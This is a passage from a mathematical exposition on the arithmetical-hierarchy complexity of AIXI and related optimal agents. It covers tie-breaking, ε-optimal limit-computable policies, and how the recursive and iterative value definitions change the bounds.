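V(ha) > V(ha′) for every action a′ that ranks above a, and

V(ha) ≥ V(ha′) for every action a′ that ranks below a.

A robot that breaks ties in the order left, straight, right goes straight when that is strictly better than going left and at least as good as going right. The first condition is Σ⁰₂ and the second is Π⁰₂. A machine with an oracle for Σ⁰₂ questions can check both, so the policy is Δ⁰₃. The same argument shows that, for every n, if V_opt is Δ⁰ₙ, then some optimal policy is Δ⁰ₙ₊₁.

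AIXI is Δ⁰₃ on every reference machine, but only if ties are broken in a suitable way. In an environment where every percept has reward 1 whatever the agent does, every policy is optimal, including policies outside the arithmetical hierarchy. "AIXI is Δ⁰₃" therefore means that at least one optimal policy for ξ is Δ⁰₃.

The theorem also gives the level of AIMU, the agent that knows its environment. The environment μ is a measure, so, as with M_norm, approximations from below also provide approximations from above. With a computable discount function, a program can stop planning once the remaining rewards are too small to matter at the chosen precision. It can therefore compute the optimal value to any precision, so by the theorem exact AIMU is Δ⁰₂.

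Ties can make even AIMU incomputable. Consider an environment that first sends the agent the code of a randomly chosen program p and then lets it choose between α and β. After α, the agent receives reward 1 at every step. After β, the rewards are the same, except that if p halts after exactly j steps, the jth reward is 0. A computer can simulate this environment. If p never halts, the two actions have the same value, and otherwise α is better. An agent that breaks ties in favor of β therefore takes β exactly when p never halts, so no program can compute its policy. The policy is still limit computable, like the halting problem.

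A fixed lifespan does not make AIXI's problem easier. Leike and Hutter also considered agents that count only the rewards up to some step m. For any single m, only finitely many histories matter, so some program can store the optimal policy as a finite table. It is harder to compute the optimal policy with m as an input. For this task, the 2015 paper lists the same bounds as for AIXI with an infinite horizon and the recursive value.

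### No program computes AIXI

The proof that prediction is incomputable constructs a sequence in which each symbol is the one less likely under M. For AIXI, Leike and Hutter similarly construct an environment that rewards the agent only for departing from its own policy.

Suppose that a program computes a policy π that is optimal for ξ. Then we can construct an environment μ that runs this program and compares the agent's action at every step with the one π would take. The reward is 0 until the two actions first differ, and 1 from that step on, whatever the agent does later. Since π is computable, so is μ, and ξ includes μ with some weight w(μ) > 0.

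Now let π act in μ. It never departs from itself, so it only ever receives 0, and its true value in μ is 0 after every step. As the first section explained, the value that ξ assigns to a policy converges to the policy's true value along the history that the policy produces. The value that ξ assigns to π therefore converges to 0. Since π is supposed to be optimal for ξ, this is also the highest value that any policy can reach under ξ. At some step, after some history h, it must fall below w(μ):

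V_opt(h) < w(μ).

But at that step the agent could take a different action. If the environment is μ, this would bring reward 1 from then on, which is a value of 1. The agent cannot rule μ out, because μ gave probability 1 to every percept so far. Its weight after the history h is

w(μ) · 1 / ξ(e₁…eₜ₋₁ ‖ a₁…aₜ₋₁) ≥ w(μ),

because the probability in the denominator is at most 1. The other environments in the mixture cannot contribute a negative amount, since rewards are at least 0. So the value of deviating is at least w(μ), which gives

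V_opt(h) ≥ w(μ).

The two inequalities contradict each other, so π cannot be computable.

Suppose, for example, that w(μ) is one in a million. The agent then always assigns a probability of at least one in a million to a different action bringing the maximum reward forever. At first, other environments in the mixture may offer it better prospects. But as it keeps receiving 0, the value it expects from continuing with its present policy eventually drops below one millionth. An optimal agent would then deviate, which contradicts the assumption that π is both optimal and the policy that μ was built to match.

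The proof makes no assumption about how π breaks ties, and it works for every reference machine because every machine gives μ a positive weight. It does require π to be exactly optimal, since a policy that may fall short of the best value by more than w(μ) need not deviate.

The argument does not carry over to limit computability. If π were limit computable, an environment that depends on π's true choices might also be only limit computable. AIXI's mixture need not contain such an environment, and the argument reaches a contradiction only if the environment has weight in the mixture. The result thus places AIXI above Δ⁰₁ on every machine but does not determine whether AIXI is in Δ⁰₂.

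*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which builds on AIXI to model agents that are part of their environment, states that ξ is lower semicomputable but the AIXI agent is not. For a deterministic policy, this is no stronger than saying that AIXI is incomputable, since any deterministic policy that is lower semicomputable (Σ⁰₁) is also computable (Δ⁰₁).

### A tie that encodes a hard question

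For AINU, the optimal agent for a given lower semicomputable environment, Leike and Hutter prove a stronger lower bound. They construct an environment ν in which the agent's choice answers any chosen Π⁰₂ question. Take the standard example, the set A of programs that halt on every input. The environment then works as follows:

1. It draws a hidden input i with probability 2^(−(i+1)), counting from i = 0.
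2. It sends the agent a random number n, in the form of n ones followed by a zero, with reward 0 throughout.
3. If the agent now takes β, it receives reward 1 forever.
4. If the agent takes α, the environment runs program n on the hidden input i. If n halts, the agent receives reward 1 forever. If n never halts, no further percept arrives.

The value of β is always 1, and the value of α is the total probability of the inputs on which n halts. For example, if n halts on every input except 3, the value of α is 15/16. If n halts on every input, the value of α is 1, which ties with β. An agent that breaks ties in favor of α therefore takes α exactly when n is in A. The same construction works for every Π⁰₂ set, so this agent's policy is Π⁰₂-hard and therefore not limit computable.

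The construction works only if the environment can stop producing percepts. While program n is running, the agent waits for its next percept, possibly forever. The probability of a reward after α is lower semicomputable, because a program can raise its estimate whenever n halts on another input. If the environment had to send a reward of 0 when n does not halt, it would have to solve the halting problem. A computable environment that never stops producing percepts cannot make the agent wait forever, which is why AIMU remains in Δ⁰₂.

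The result also depends heavily on the rule for ties. In this environment β is always an optimal action, so an agent that always takes β is optimal and trivially computable. Acting optimally is Π⁰₂-hard here if the agent must also break ties in favor of α.

A modified environment makes every optimal policy hard, however it breaks ties. It uses two disjoint Σ⁰₂ sets A and B that no Δ⁰₂ set separates, meaning that no Δ⁰₂ set contains all of A and none of B. A standard example is to let A contain the codes of machines with a halting oracle that output 0 when run on their own code, and B the codes of those that output 1. If a Δ⁰₂ set S separated the two, a machine with a halting oracle could output 1 for every number in S and 0 for every other number. Run on its own code, this machine could not output 1, because its code would then be in B and so outside S, where it outputs 0. It could not output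 0 either, because its code would then be in A and so in S, where it outputs 1.

The statements "n is not in A" and "n is not in B" are both Π⁰₂, so each has the form "for every i there is a k". The modified environment again draws a hidden i and sends the agent a number n. After α, it searches for a k that confirms "n is not in B" for this i. After β, it does the same for "n is not in A". If the search succeeds, the environment gives reward 1 forever. Otherwise it outputs nothing more.

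| Number n | Value of α | Value of β | Optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| in A | 1 | less than 1 | α |
| in B | less than 1 | 1 | β |
| in neither | 1 | 1 | either |

Every optimal policy takes α after each number in A and after no number in B. If such a policy were limit computable, the numbers after which it takes α would form a Δ⁰₂ set that separates A from B, which is impossible. So no optimal policy for this environment is limit computable.

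### Is AIXI limit computable?

The abstract of Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper says that AIXI is not limit computable, and Leike's thesis repeats the statement. With the recursive value, however, the bounds in their tables do not establish it:

| Exact agent, recursive value | Upper bound | Lower bound | The lower bound holds for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMU | Δ⁰₂ | none listed | – |
| AINU | Δ⁰₃ | Π⁰₂-hard | one constructed environment |
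| AIXI | Δ⁰₃ | not computable | every reference machine |
| AIXI | Δ⁰₃ | Σ⁰₁-hard | one constructed machine |

AIXI could be Σ⁰₁-hard and still be limit computable, as the halting problem is. The Π⁰₂-hardness of AINU does not rule this out, because it concerns a specially designed environment rather than ξ.

The claim has a firmer basis in the 2015 paper, because "AIXI" there refers by default to the agent with the iterative value W, for which the paper gives a Π⁰₂-hardness result on one constructed machine. The thesis and the 2018 journal version made the recursive value the standard definition but kept the claim. The journal version's table still lists AIXI as Σ⁰₁-hard and Δ⁰₃. Leike and Hutter are more cautious on one point in its abstract, where they report matching lower bounds "in most cases".

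Including the environment ν from the tie construction in a universal mixture with a large weight would not close the gap, because the rest of the mixture would disturb the tie. Suppose that program n halts on every input except 40. Then α is worse than β in ν by only 2^(−41), and a slightly larger preference for α elsewhere in the mixture would reverse the choice. If n halts on every input, the slightest preference for β elsewhere would break the tie in the wrong direction. Giving ν more weight cannot prevent this, because the differences that matter in ν can be arbitrarily small.

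The proof that M̄ is not limit computable had to deal with the same kind of interference, and Leike and Hutter removed it there by adding a mirror image of the original machine. They do not apply this method to AIXI, but it works for AIXI as well. Let ξ* be an environment that behaves like ξ except that, in the step after the first observation of a zero, it treats α as β and β as α. Now combine the three environments:

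ξ′ = ½ ν + ¼ ξ + ¼ ξ*.

This is again a universal mixture, because it contains ξ, and with it every lower semicomputable environment, with positive weight. After the agent has received a number n from ν's code, ξ and ξ* together respond to α exactly as they respond to β. Whatever the agent can achieve in them after one action, it can also achieve after the other. In ν, the rewards after this choice do not depend on any later action, so the agent can plan its later actions entirely for ξ and ξ*. The contribution from ξ and ξ* is therefore the same for both actions and cancels:

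V_ξ′(hα) − V_ξ′(hβ) = c · (V_ν(hα) − V_ν(hβ)).

The factor c, which is the weight of ν after the history h, is positive, so the agent for ξ′ has a tie exactly when the agent for ν does, and otherwise both prefer the same action. If the agent for ξ′ favours α in ties, its policy is Π⁰₂-hard. If the modified environment replaces ν, no optimal policy for ξ′ is limit computable, however it breaks ties. The claim that AIXI is not limit computable therefore also holds for the recursive value, for at least one universal mixture.

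This argument depends on a mixture with a built-in symmetry and does not cover other reference machines. If ties occurred after only finitely many histories on some machine, AIXI would be limit computable there. A program could store the right action for each of those histories in a table and, after every other history, follow the action with the higher estimated value. Proving that AIXI is not limit computable on a given machine therefore requires showing that its mixture produces infinitely many ties, but this is not sufficient, since the ties might follow a pattern that a program can recognise.

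The journal version leaves open whether some universal mixture produces infinitely many ties, and whether some universal mixture produces only finitely many. Leike and Hutter ask both questions only for the iterative value. For the recursive value, the answer to the first question is yes, because the mirrored mixture ½ξ + ½ξ* produces a tie after every history that ends with the first zero. The second question matters more for an ordinary reference machine, which has no such symmetry. On such a machine, a tie would require two infinite sums over all environments to be exactly equal. Newer results on the computability of values do not settle whether this happens. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives conditions under which the value of a policy is lower semicomputable, but two lower semicomputable values can be equal without any program being able to confirm it.

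## How much easier is it to be almost optimal?

Exact AIXI has to recognise when two actions have the same value, although either would then do equally well. An agent that accepts slightly less than the best value can ignore such ties. Leike and Hutter made this the main result of their 2015 paper on AIXI: for every ε > 0 and every reference machine, some ε-optimal policy for AIXI is limit computable, with an infinite horizon and the recursive value. Leike states the result for any mixture whose prior weights are lower semicomputable. Accepting a small loss lowers the upper bound for each agent by one level:

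| Agent | Exact policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| AIMU | Δ⁰₂ | Δ⁰₁ |
| AINU, including AIXI | Δ⁰₃ | Δ⁰₂ |

A policy π is ε-optimal in an environment ν if

V_opt(h) − V^π(h) < ε for every history h.

The condition covers every history because, as Leike points out, a policy that is ε-optimal at the start need not be ε-optimal later. With geometric discounting at factor g = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the ε-effective horizon is 44 steps, since 0.9⁴⁴ is about 0.0097. A policy could act perfectly for 44 steps and then choose the worst action forever. Its loss would still be below 0.01 measured from the start, but could be as large as 1 measured from step 45.

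### Choosing by rounded values

The construction replaces exact values with points on a grid, spaced δ/2 apart for a chosen tolerance δ. For δ = 0.1, the points are 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1. For each action, the agent finds a grid point within δ/2 of the action's value. It then takes the action with the highest grid point, breaking ties by a fixed order.

Suppose the agent takes a, and b is any other action. Their grid points satisfy q_a ≥ q_b, so

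V(hb) ≤ q_b + δ/2 ≤ q_a + δ/2 ≤ V(ha) + δ.

The chosen action is therefore at most δ worse than the best one. If two actions have values 0.72 and 0.70, both may end up at the grid point 0.70. The agent then takes whichever comes first in its order and loses at most 0.02. If two actions have equal values, they may end up at different grid points, but the agent loses nothing by choosing one over the other.

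A machine with a halting oracle can estimate the optimal value to any precision, so it can find a grid point near each action's value and then stop. An ordinary program can imitate this machine with guesses that converge, which makes an almost optimal policy limit computable.

The program can also work directly from its guesses at the values. It keeps its current grid point until a guess is more than 0.05 away, and only then moves to the grid point nearest that guess. Once the guesses are close enough together, it never moves again. If it rounded every guess to the nearest grid point, it might never stop switching, because when the true value is 0.725, halfway between 0.70 and 0.75, the guesses may fall on alternate sides forever.

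The argument requires only that V_opt be limit computable, and it also works at higher levels of the arithmetical hierarchy. If V_opt is Δ⁰ₙ, some ε-optimal policy is also Δ⁰ₙ, whereas the corresponding theorem for exactly optimal policies gives Δ⁰ₙ₊₁. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* notes that a lower semicomputable value function would not directly improve the result for AIXI.

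### How the errors add up

The inequality above bounds the loss from a single choice, on the assumption that the agent acts optimally afterwards. But the agent will use the same approximate method at the next step, and at every step after that. Let Lₜ be the largest possible difference between V_opt and V^π after histories that end just before step t. The Bellman equation gives

Lₜ ≤ δ + (Γₜ₊₁/Γₜ) · Lₜ₊₁.

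With geometric discounting, Γₜ₊₁/Γₜ is always g, so the total loss is at most

δ + gδ + g²δ + … = δ/(1 − g).

For δ = 0.01 and g = 0.9, this is 0.1, ten times the loss at a single step. The loss can be this large. Suppose α always gives a reward of 0.6 and β always gives 0.5. The immediate reward makes up a tenth of the value, so taking β once lowers the value by 0.01, from 0.60 to 0.59. An agent with a tolerance of 0.01 may therefore take β. If it does so at every step, its value is 0.5 instead of 0.6.

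Leike and Hutter's proof sets δ = ε and gives the bound only for a single step, which leaves a gap. With geometric discounting, any δ below ε(1 − g) closes the gap, but with other discount functions there may be no constant δ that works. For example, an environment might at first give a reward of 1 at every step, but permanently lower the reward by 0.01 each time the agent chooses β. One such choice lowers the value by 0.01, but after 100 of them there is no reward left. With weights 1/t², an agent that is a million steps old has about 99.99% of its remaining weight beyond the next 100 steps, so it could lose nearly all of the value through choices that each lower it by only 0.01.

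Tolerances that shrink over time solve the problem for every discount function. Let the agent use the tolerance ε · 2^(−t) at step t. Even if discounting did nothing to reduce later losses, the losses from step t onward would add up to at most

ε · (2^(−t) + 2^(−t−1) + …) = ε · 2^(1−t).

At t = 1 this is ε. Discounting makes the actual total strictly smaller, so the policy is ε-optimal after every history. The program can calculate each tolerance in advance and refine its grid at each step, so the policy remains limit computable.

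This policy's loss also shrinks over time, falling below ε/1000 from step 11 onward. Leike and Hutter remark that ε may itself fall to 0 at any computable rate. The same method works for a decreasing computable sequence ε₁, ε₂, …, since a tolerance of εₜ · 2^(−t) at step t keeps the loss from that step onward below εₜ. They conclude that settling for ε-optimal policies is not very restrictive.

An agent's loss in value may vanish even if it never settles on the same actions as exact AIXI. If the difference in value between two actions shrinks faster than the tolerance, the agent may keep choosing the slightly worse one.

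The guarantee also concerns the value under ξ, which may differ from the value in the true environment. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, use a stricter standard, strong asymptotic ε-optimality. It requires that, in every environment of a given class, the policy's value eventually come within ε of the best possible, apart from an error that goes to zero. They cite a 2011 theorem by Lattimore and Hutter showing that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, meets this standard for any ε below 1/4. The limit-computable policies described here are deterministic, so they fail it too, however closely they match AIXI's value.

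### Even an almost optimal agent may have to solve the halting problem

For the lower bound, Leike and Hutter construct an environment ν in which the wrong choice is always expensive:

1. At first, ν behaves exactly like ξ. This continues until the observations consist of n ones followed by a zero.
2. If the agent now takes α, it receives reward 1/2 forever.
3. If it takes β, the environment runs program n. If the program halts, the agent receives reward 1 forever. If not, no further percept arrives.

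They then form the mixture

ξ′ = ½ν + ⅛ξ,

which is universal because it contains ξ. Up to the agent's choice, ν and ξ give every percept the same probability, so the history does not change their relative weights. After division by the total of 5/8, ν has weight 4/5 and ξ has weight 1/5. Whatever ξ contributes to the value of an action lies between 0 and 1/5, which gives these bounds:

| Program n | Value of α | Value of β |
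|---|---|---|
| halts | at most 3/5 | at least 4/5 |
| never halts | at least 2/5 | at most 1/5 |

The better action is ahead by at least 1/5 in both cases. Leike and Hutter use the weights 1/2 and 1/8 without dividing by their total, which gives a weaker bound of 1/8, and they choose ε = 1/9. Every 1/9-optimal policy for ξ′ takes β exactly when program n halts. One can therefore find out whether a program halts by writing down a history with the corresponding observations and looking up the policy's next action, so the policy is Σ⁰₁-hard. The same is true for any smaller ε, since an ε-optimal policy is then also 1/9-optimal.

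The gap is too large for the rest of the mixture to reverse the choice, so the rest does not have to cancel out, although it had to for exact AIXI.

On this constructed machine, the upper bound of Δ⁰₂ cannot be improved. An ε-optimal policy must solve the halting problem, so it cannot be computable. It therefore cannot be Σ⁰₁ or Π⁰₁ either, because any deterministic policy at those levels is computable.

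### Can a computable policy be ε-optimal on another machine?

The proof that exact AIXI is incomputable works for every reference machine, but it does not carry over directly to a fixed ε. Suppose a computable policy π is ε-optimal, and let it act in the environment μ that gives reward 0 until the agent departs from π and reward 1 from then on. As before, the value of π under ξ converges to 0. If π were exactly optimal, the optimal value would also converge to 0, but ε-optimality only requires the optimal value to end up below roughly ε. Departing from π still has a value of at least w(μ), so there is a contradiction only if ε is smaller than w(μ).

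That weight is usually tiny, because a description of μ has to include a program for π. If the shortest description of μ has 1,000 bits, w(μ) is around 2^(−1000), and the argument excludes only values of ε below about 10^(−301). Even with more experience, μ keeps only a tiny share of the total weight, because an environment that pays 0 whatever the agent does predicts exactly the same percepts and has a much shorter program.

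If the tolerance falls to 0, however, it eventually drops below w(μ). So on every reference machine, no computable policy has a loss that goes to zero along every history, although some limit-computable policy does.

A different environment, which Leike and Hutter do not consider, rules out a fixed ε as well. It works for every reference machine and every ε below 1. Unlike μ, it lets ξ learn what happens when the agent departs from π.

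Let π be any computable policy, and divide time into episodes, each long enough to hold 99% of the discount weight that remains at its start. For g = 0.9, 44 steps are enough. At the first step of each episode, an environment μ′ compares the agent's action with the one π would take. If they are the same, the reward is 0 at every step of the episode, and otherwise it is 1 at every step. μ′ is computable because π is, so ξ includes it with some weight w(μ′) > 0.

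In each episode, the agent can follow π throughout or take a different first action and then follow π. Even if it always takes the course for which ξ gives the lower probability to the percepts that μ′ will produce, ξ's predictions cannot be bad very often. Since μ′ gives its own percepts probability 1, the probability that ξ gives to all of them together never falls below w(μ′). If this weight is 2^(−1000), ξ can give the correct percepts a probability below 0.9 in at most 6,578 episodes, because 0.9⁶⁵⁷⁹ is less than 2^(−1000).

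One of the first 6,579 episodes must therefore begin with a history after which ξ predicts the outcome of both courses with a probability of at least 0.9. At that point, ξ assigns the following values:

- Following π is worth at most 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11. The first term allows for a wrong prediction and the second for rewards after the episode.
- Departing from π is worth at least 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891.

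The policy π falls short of the optimal value by more than 0.78, so it is not ε-optimal for any ε up to 0.78. Longer episodes and a stricter standard for the predictions bring the shortfall as close to 1 as desired. Since π could be any computable policy, no ε-optimal policy for AIXI is computable.

This argument requires π to be ε-optimal after every history, including those that contain actions π would never take, so it does not rule out a computable policy that is close to optimal only on the histories it produces itself. The argument also proves only that π is incomputable, which is weaker than Σ⁰₁-hardness. Leike and Hutter leave open whether their hardness result holds for every universal machine.

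### A known environment makes the problem computable

A program that plans for AIMU can stop looking ahead once the remaining rewards are too small to matter. No reward exceeds 1, so the rewards from step m onward contribute at most Γₘ/Γₜ to the value at step t.

For g = 0.9, looking 44 steps ahead captures all but 0.0097 of the weight. If the program can calculate the probabilities exactly, each choice then loses at most 0.0097, and the total loss is at most 0.097. If it can only approximate them, it needs a slightly longer horizon to leave room for the approximation error. Either way, it searches a finite tree and stops, so ε-optimal AIMU is computable. The search can still be enormous, since a full 44-step tree with two actions and two percepts has 4⁴⁴ branches, or about 3 × 10²⁶.

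Because of ties, exact AIMU is only limit computable. In the previous section's example, β forfeits the jth reward if program p halts after j steps, and otherwise ties with α. An agent that accepts a loss of 0.01 doesn't need to know whether p ever halts. With g = 0.9, it can run p for 22 steps and choose either action if p has not halted, because the reward that β might still forfeit is worth less than 0.01.

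A fixed horizon may be too short for some environments and discount functions. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) reports experiments with a version of AIMU that estimates values by random sampling. With a horizon of 10 steps, the agent's search missed a more delayed reward in some runs. Under power discounting, where the effective horizon grows with age, the agent at first took an instant reward over a delayed one, but it later began to collect the delayed reward and soon did so consistently. AIMU has to search a deeper tree as it ages to remain ε-optimal under such a discount function, but each search is still finite.

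AIXI can cut off its horizon in the same way, since the bound Γₘ/Γₜ holds in every environment. Its remaining difficulty is that the conditional probabilities of ξ are only limit computable, even one step ahead. AIMU avoids this difficulty because the probabilities of its percepts are what Wyeth and colleagues call estimable, so a program can approximate them to any precision chosen in advance.

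## Why does the definition of value change the answer?

The limit-computable agent of the previous section maximises the recursive value V, which counts every reward that arrives before the environment ends. Hutter's 2005 definition for an infinite horizon, the iterative value W, counts only the rewards in histories that never end. Under W, AIXI's upper bounds rise by one level, and on some reference machines even an almost optimal version is not limit computable. The two definitions differ only in how they treat the probability lost when an environment ends, so the choice between them depends on what it means.

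### Two ways to add up rewards

For a policy π and a history h that ends just before step t, the two values are

V^π_ν(h) = (1/Γₜ) · lim [Σ ν(eₜ | h) · γₜrₜ + … + Σ ν(eₜ…eₘ | h) · γₘrₘ]

W^π_ν(h) = (1/Γₜ) · lim Σ ν(eₜ…eₘ | h) · [γₜrₜ + … + γₘrₘ].

The horizon m goes to infinity, the sums run over the possible percepts, and the actions follow π. V multiplies each reward by the probability that it arrives, whereas W multiplies each reward by the probability that all percepts up to the horizon arrive.

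If the environment is a measure, the probabilities of all continuations of eₜ…eₖ add up to the probability of eₜ…eₖ. Each reward then has the same total weight in both formulas, so V and W are equal and AIMU is the same agent under either. If the environment is a semimeasure, the probabilities of the continuations may add up to less, so W can be smaller than V.

Leike and Hutter trace W back to game-playing programs, which search a tree of moves to a fixed depth and score the positions at the bottom. W applies this method to an environment governed by chance and lets the depth grow. The total reward of a history counts only at the bottom of the tree, so a history that stops early adds nothing to the value.

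Suppose the weights are γₜ = 2^(−t), and the agent's first action decides everything that follows:

| First action | What follows | V | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | reward 1, then the environment stops | 0.5 | 0 |
| β | reward 0.01, then reward 0 forever | 0.005 | 0.005 |

After α, no sequence of two or more percepts has positive probability, so the sum in W is 0 from m = 2 onward. An agent that maximises W therefore takes β and receives a hundredth of the reward it could have had. Leike proves that the loss can be arbitrarily extreme, because the agent would still take β if β gave only a billionth of that reward.

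W never divides by the probability of survival, so it does not strictly condition on surviving forever, as Leike describes it. If a policy earns reward 1 forever with probability 1/2, and otherwise the environment ends at once, W is 1/2, whereas the expectation conditional on survival is 1. An agent that maximises W will give up almost any reward to avoid an ending, a risk that an agent conditioning on survival would ignore.

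W can also make an agent abandon its own plans. Suppose the first reward is 1 whatever the agent does. At step 2 it can choose a safe action, which leads to reward 0 forever, or a risky one. The risky action ends the environment with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to reward 1 forever.

| Point of view | W of the safe action | W of the risky action |
|---|---|---|
| before step 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
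| before step 2 | 0 | 0.1 |

At the start, the agent plans to play safe, because an ending would cancel the first reward too. Once it has received that reward, W no longer includes it, so the agent takes the risk. Under V, the risky action is better both before step 1 (0.55 to 0.5) and before step 2 (0.1 to 0). Under W, no policy can be optimal at both times. The levels below therefore describe an agent that works out the optimal W again after every history and takes an action with the highest value, or one within ε of it.

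### Where the extra quantifier enters

The numerator of V never falls as the horizon grows, so a finite calculation can establish a lower bound that holds for good. W offers no such bound. In the coin-tossing program from the first section, with reward 1 for each percept, the sums for horizons 1, 2 and 3 are:

| Horizon | 1 | 2 | 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1/2 | 5/8 | 21/32 | 2/3 |
| W | 1/2 | 3/8 | 7/32 | 0 |

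A longer horizon adds rewards to the total in W but also lowers the probability of reaching the horizon. We therefore can't infer anything definite about the limit from a high value at one horizon.

For each horizon m, a program can approximate the best achievable total from below. Let φ(m, k) be its k-th guess, and let ψ(ℓ) be the ℓ-th guess from below at q times the denominator. Unless the two sides are exactly equal, the optimal value W_opt(h) exceeds q when

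∀ℓ ∀m₀ ∃m ≥ m₀ ∃k: φ(m, k) > ψ(ℓ).

For every starting point m₀, there must be a later horizon at which the total is still large enough. Neighbouring quantifiers of the same type merge, leaving the form ∀∃, so W_opt is Π⁰₂. V does not need the starting point m₀. One sufficiently high guess at the numerator can exceed all guesses ψ(ℓ), so V_opt also has an ∃∀ form and is therefore in Δ⁰₂.

Discounting does not solve the problem, because it limits how much later rewards can add but not how much of the probability of survival later steps can remove. The limit on rewards lets a machine with a halting oracle calculate V_opt to any precision by choosing a long enough horizon. The same machine can approach W_opt from above by assuming at each horizon that all later rewards will be 1 and that the environment will not end. In the coin-tossing program, these upper bounds are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on,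 but the machine cannot generally determine how far such bounds will fall.

Leike and Hutter compare W with M̄, the version of Solomonoff's prior that leaves out every program with finite output. Both are Π⁰₂ because they depend on which programs keep printing forever.

### One level higher

Since W_opt is Π⁰₂, it is also Δ⁰₃. Exact maximisation adds a level because of ties, and accepting a small loss avoids this, as with V. Leike and Hutter obtain these bounds for an infinite horizon:

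| Agent under W | Exact | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIMU | Δ⁰₂ | Δ⁰₁ |
| AINU | Δ⁰₄, Σ⁰₃-hard | Δ⁰₃, Π⁰₂-hard |
| AIXI | Δ⁰₄, Π⁰₂-hard | Δ⁰₃, Π⁰₂-hard |

The hardness results for AINU hold for one constructed environment, and those for AIXI hold for one constructed universal mixture. No Π⁰₂-hard policy is limit computable, so when ε is small, no program's guesses converge to the actions of an ε-optimal agent for that mixture.

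The proof reuses the environment ν from the lower bound for V but changes the reward after β. As before, α leads to reward 1/2 forever, and β makes the environment run program n. The environment runs the program on input 1 and gives reward 1 when the program halts, then does the same for input 2, and so on. If the program fails to halt on some input, no further percept arrives.

With weights that halve at each step, β has these values in ν:

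| Program n | V of β | W of β |
|---|---|---|
| halts on every input | 1 | 1 |
| first fails on input 40 | 1 − 2^(−39) | 0 |
| fails on input 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under V, it hardly matters if n fails to halt on input 40, because the agent has already collected almost all the reward. If n halts on the first two inputs, β is worth at least 3/4 and beats α whatever happens later. Under W, a single failure to halt cancels every reward before it. The agent must therefore know whether n halts on every input, which is the standard Π⁰₂ question.

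In the mixture ξ′ from the earlier proof, the better action is again ahead by at least 1/5, which is more than the tolerance of 1/9.

For exact AINU, Leike adds a hidden random number i, as in the proof for V. In a concrete version of this construction, α leads to reward 0 forever. After β, the agent receives reward 1 at each step for as long as program n halts on inputs i + 1, i + 2 and so on. The value of β under W is positive exactly when n halts on every input above some i, which means on all but finitely many inputs. An agent that favours α in ties therefore takes β exactly when this condition holds, and deciding whether it holds is Σ⁰₃-complete.

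As with V, this result depends on how ties are broken, and we can again remove the dependence by using two sets that are hard to separate. Let A and B be disjoint Σ⁰₃ sets that no Δ⁰₃ set separates, and let the rewards after α last while the condition for A holds and those after β last while the condition for B holds. Every exact maximiser of W then separates A and B, so no such maximiser is Δ⁰₃.

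The mirrored mixture from the section on exact AIXI works for W too, because the contributions of ξ and its mirror image still cancel. If that mixture contains the modified environment, exact AIXI under W is not Δ⁰₃ either, however it breaks ties. The Δ⁰₄ upper bound is therefore the best possible for at least one universal mixture.

The difference in level disappears if the lifetime is finite, so that only the rewards up to a fixed step m count. W then needs no limit, and its numerator is a single lower semicomputable quantity, so W_opt is Δ⁰₂, like V_opt. In the construction above, the environment would have to check only finitely many inputs. Leike and Hutter list the same bounds for both definitions in this case. The agents may still behave differently. With a lifetime of two steps and no discounting, the action α in the first example is worth 0.5 under V and 0 under W.

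### Lost probability as termination

Leike and Hutter prefer V mainly because it makes AIXI easier to approximate, and they decline to discuss whether it is reasonable to believe that an environment may end. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) take that possibility literally in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpreting the lost probability at each step as the probability that the agent dies, meaning it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions.

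They also show that V treats death like an ordinary state with no reward. For any environment ν, they construct an environment ν′ that adds a percept with reward 0. This percept appears with exactly the probability that ν loses, and then repeats forever. Every policy has the same V in ν and ν′. Since ν′ is a measure, V and W agree on it, so the two definitions differ only when an environment can end without a percept that marks the ending.

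AIXI cannot simply replace every ν in its mixture with ν′. To approximate the probability of the additional percept from below, a program would have to confirm that no ordinary percept will ever arrive. That would mean confirming that another program will never print again, which no general method can do.

The literal reading has odd consequences. An agent that knows its environment and can receive only negative rewards seeks certain death whenever it can. AIXI also assigns a lower probability to dying the more often it survives the risk. Suppose the true environment ends with probability 0.01 at each step. AIXI's mixture also contains a version that gives the same percepts but never ends. Each step the agent survives multiplies the weight of the risky version, relative to the safe one, by 0.99, so after 1,000 steps this ratio has fallen by a factor of about 23,000. Only the agent's death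 could favour the risky version, and the agent can't learn from that.

Martin and colleagues point out that this applies only to risks the agent takes. An agent that never jumps off a cliff gains no evidence that jumping is safe, so it may go on believing that a jump would kill it.

### Lost probability as ignorance

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter question whether the probability lost from AIXI's mixture has much to do with death. It is lost when programs stop printing, and Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that this tends to happen when an agent would die. A robot's destruction might instead appear in its percepts as an endless series of blank images. Wyeth and Hutter propose that a program that stops printing has only stopped making predictions, so the lost probability represents ignorance about what comes next.

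On this reading, a semimeasure ν specifies a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. A distribution p is compatible with ν if p(A) ≥ ν(A) for every event A. Suppose ν gives the next symbol probability 1/4 of being 0 and 1/4 of being 1, and leaves the remaining 1/2 unassigned. The compatible distributions are those that give each symbol a probability between 1/4 and 3/4.

To evaluate a policy, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a form of expectation that also works when probabilities do not add up. For a non-negative utility u, it is

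∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, with b running from 0 to infinity.

Suppose the symbol 0 is worth 10 and the symbol 1 is worth 2. The agent is certain to get at least 2, and under ν it has at least a 1/4 chance of getting the other 8, so the integral is 2 + 8 · 1/4 = 4. The worst compatible distribution gives the symbol 1 probability 3/4, and the expected utility under it is also 10 · 1/4 + 2 · 3/4 = 4. The integral always equals the worst-case expected utility for semimeasures of this kind when the utility is bounded, so an agent that maximises the integral chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility.

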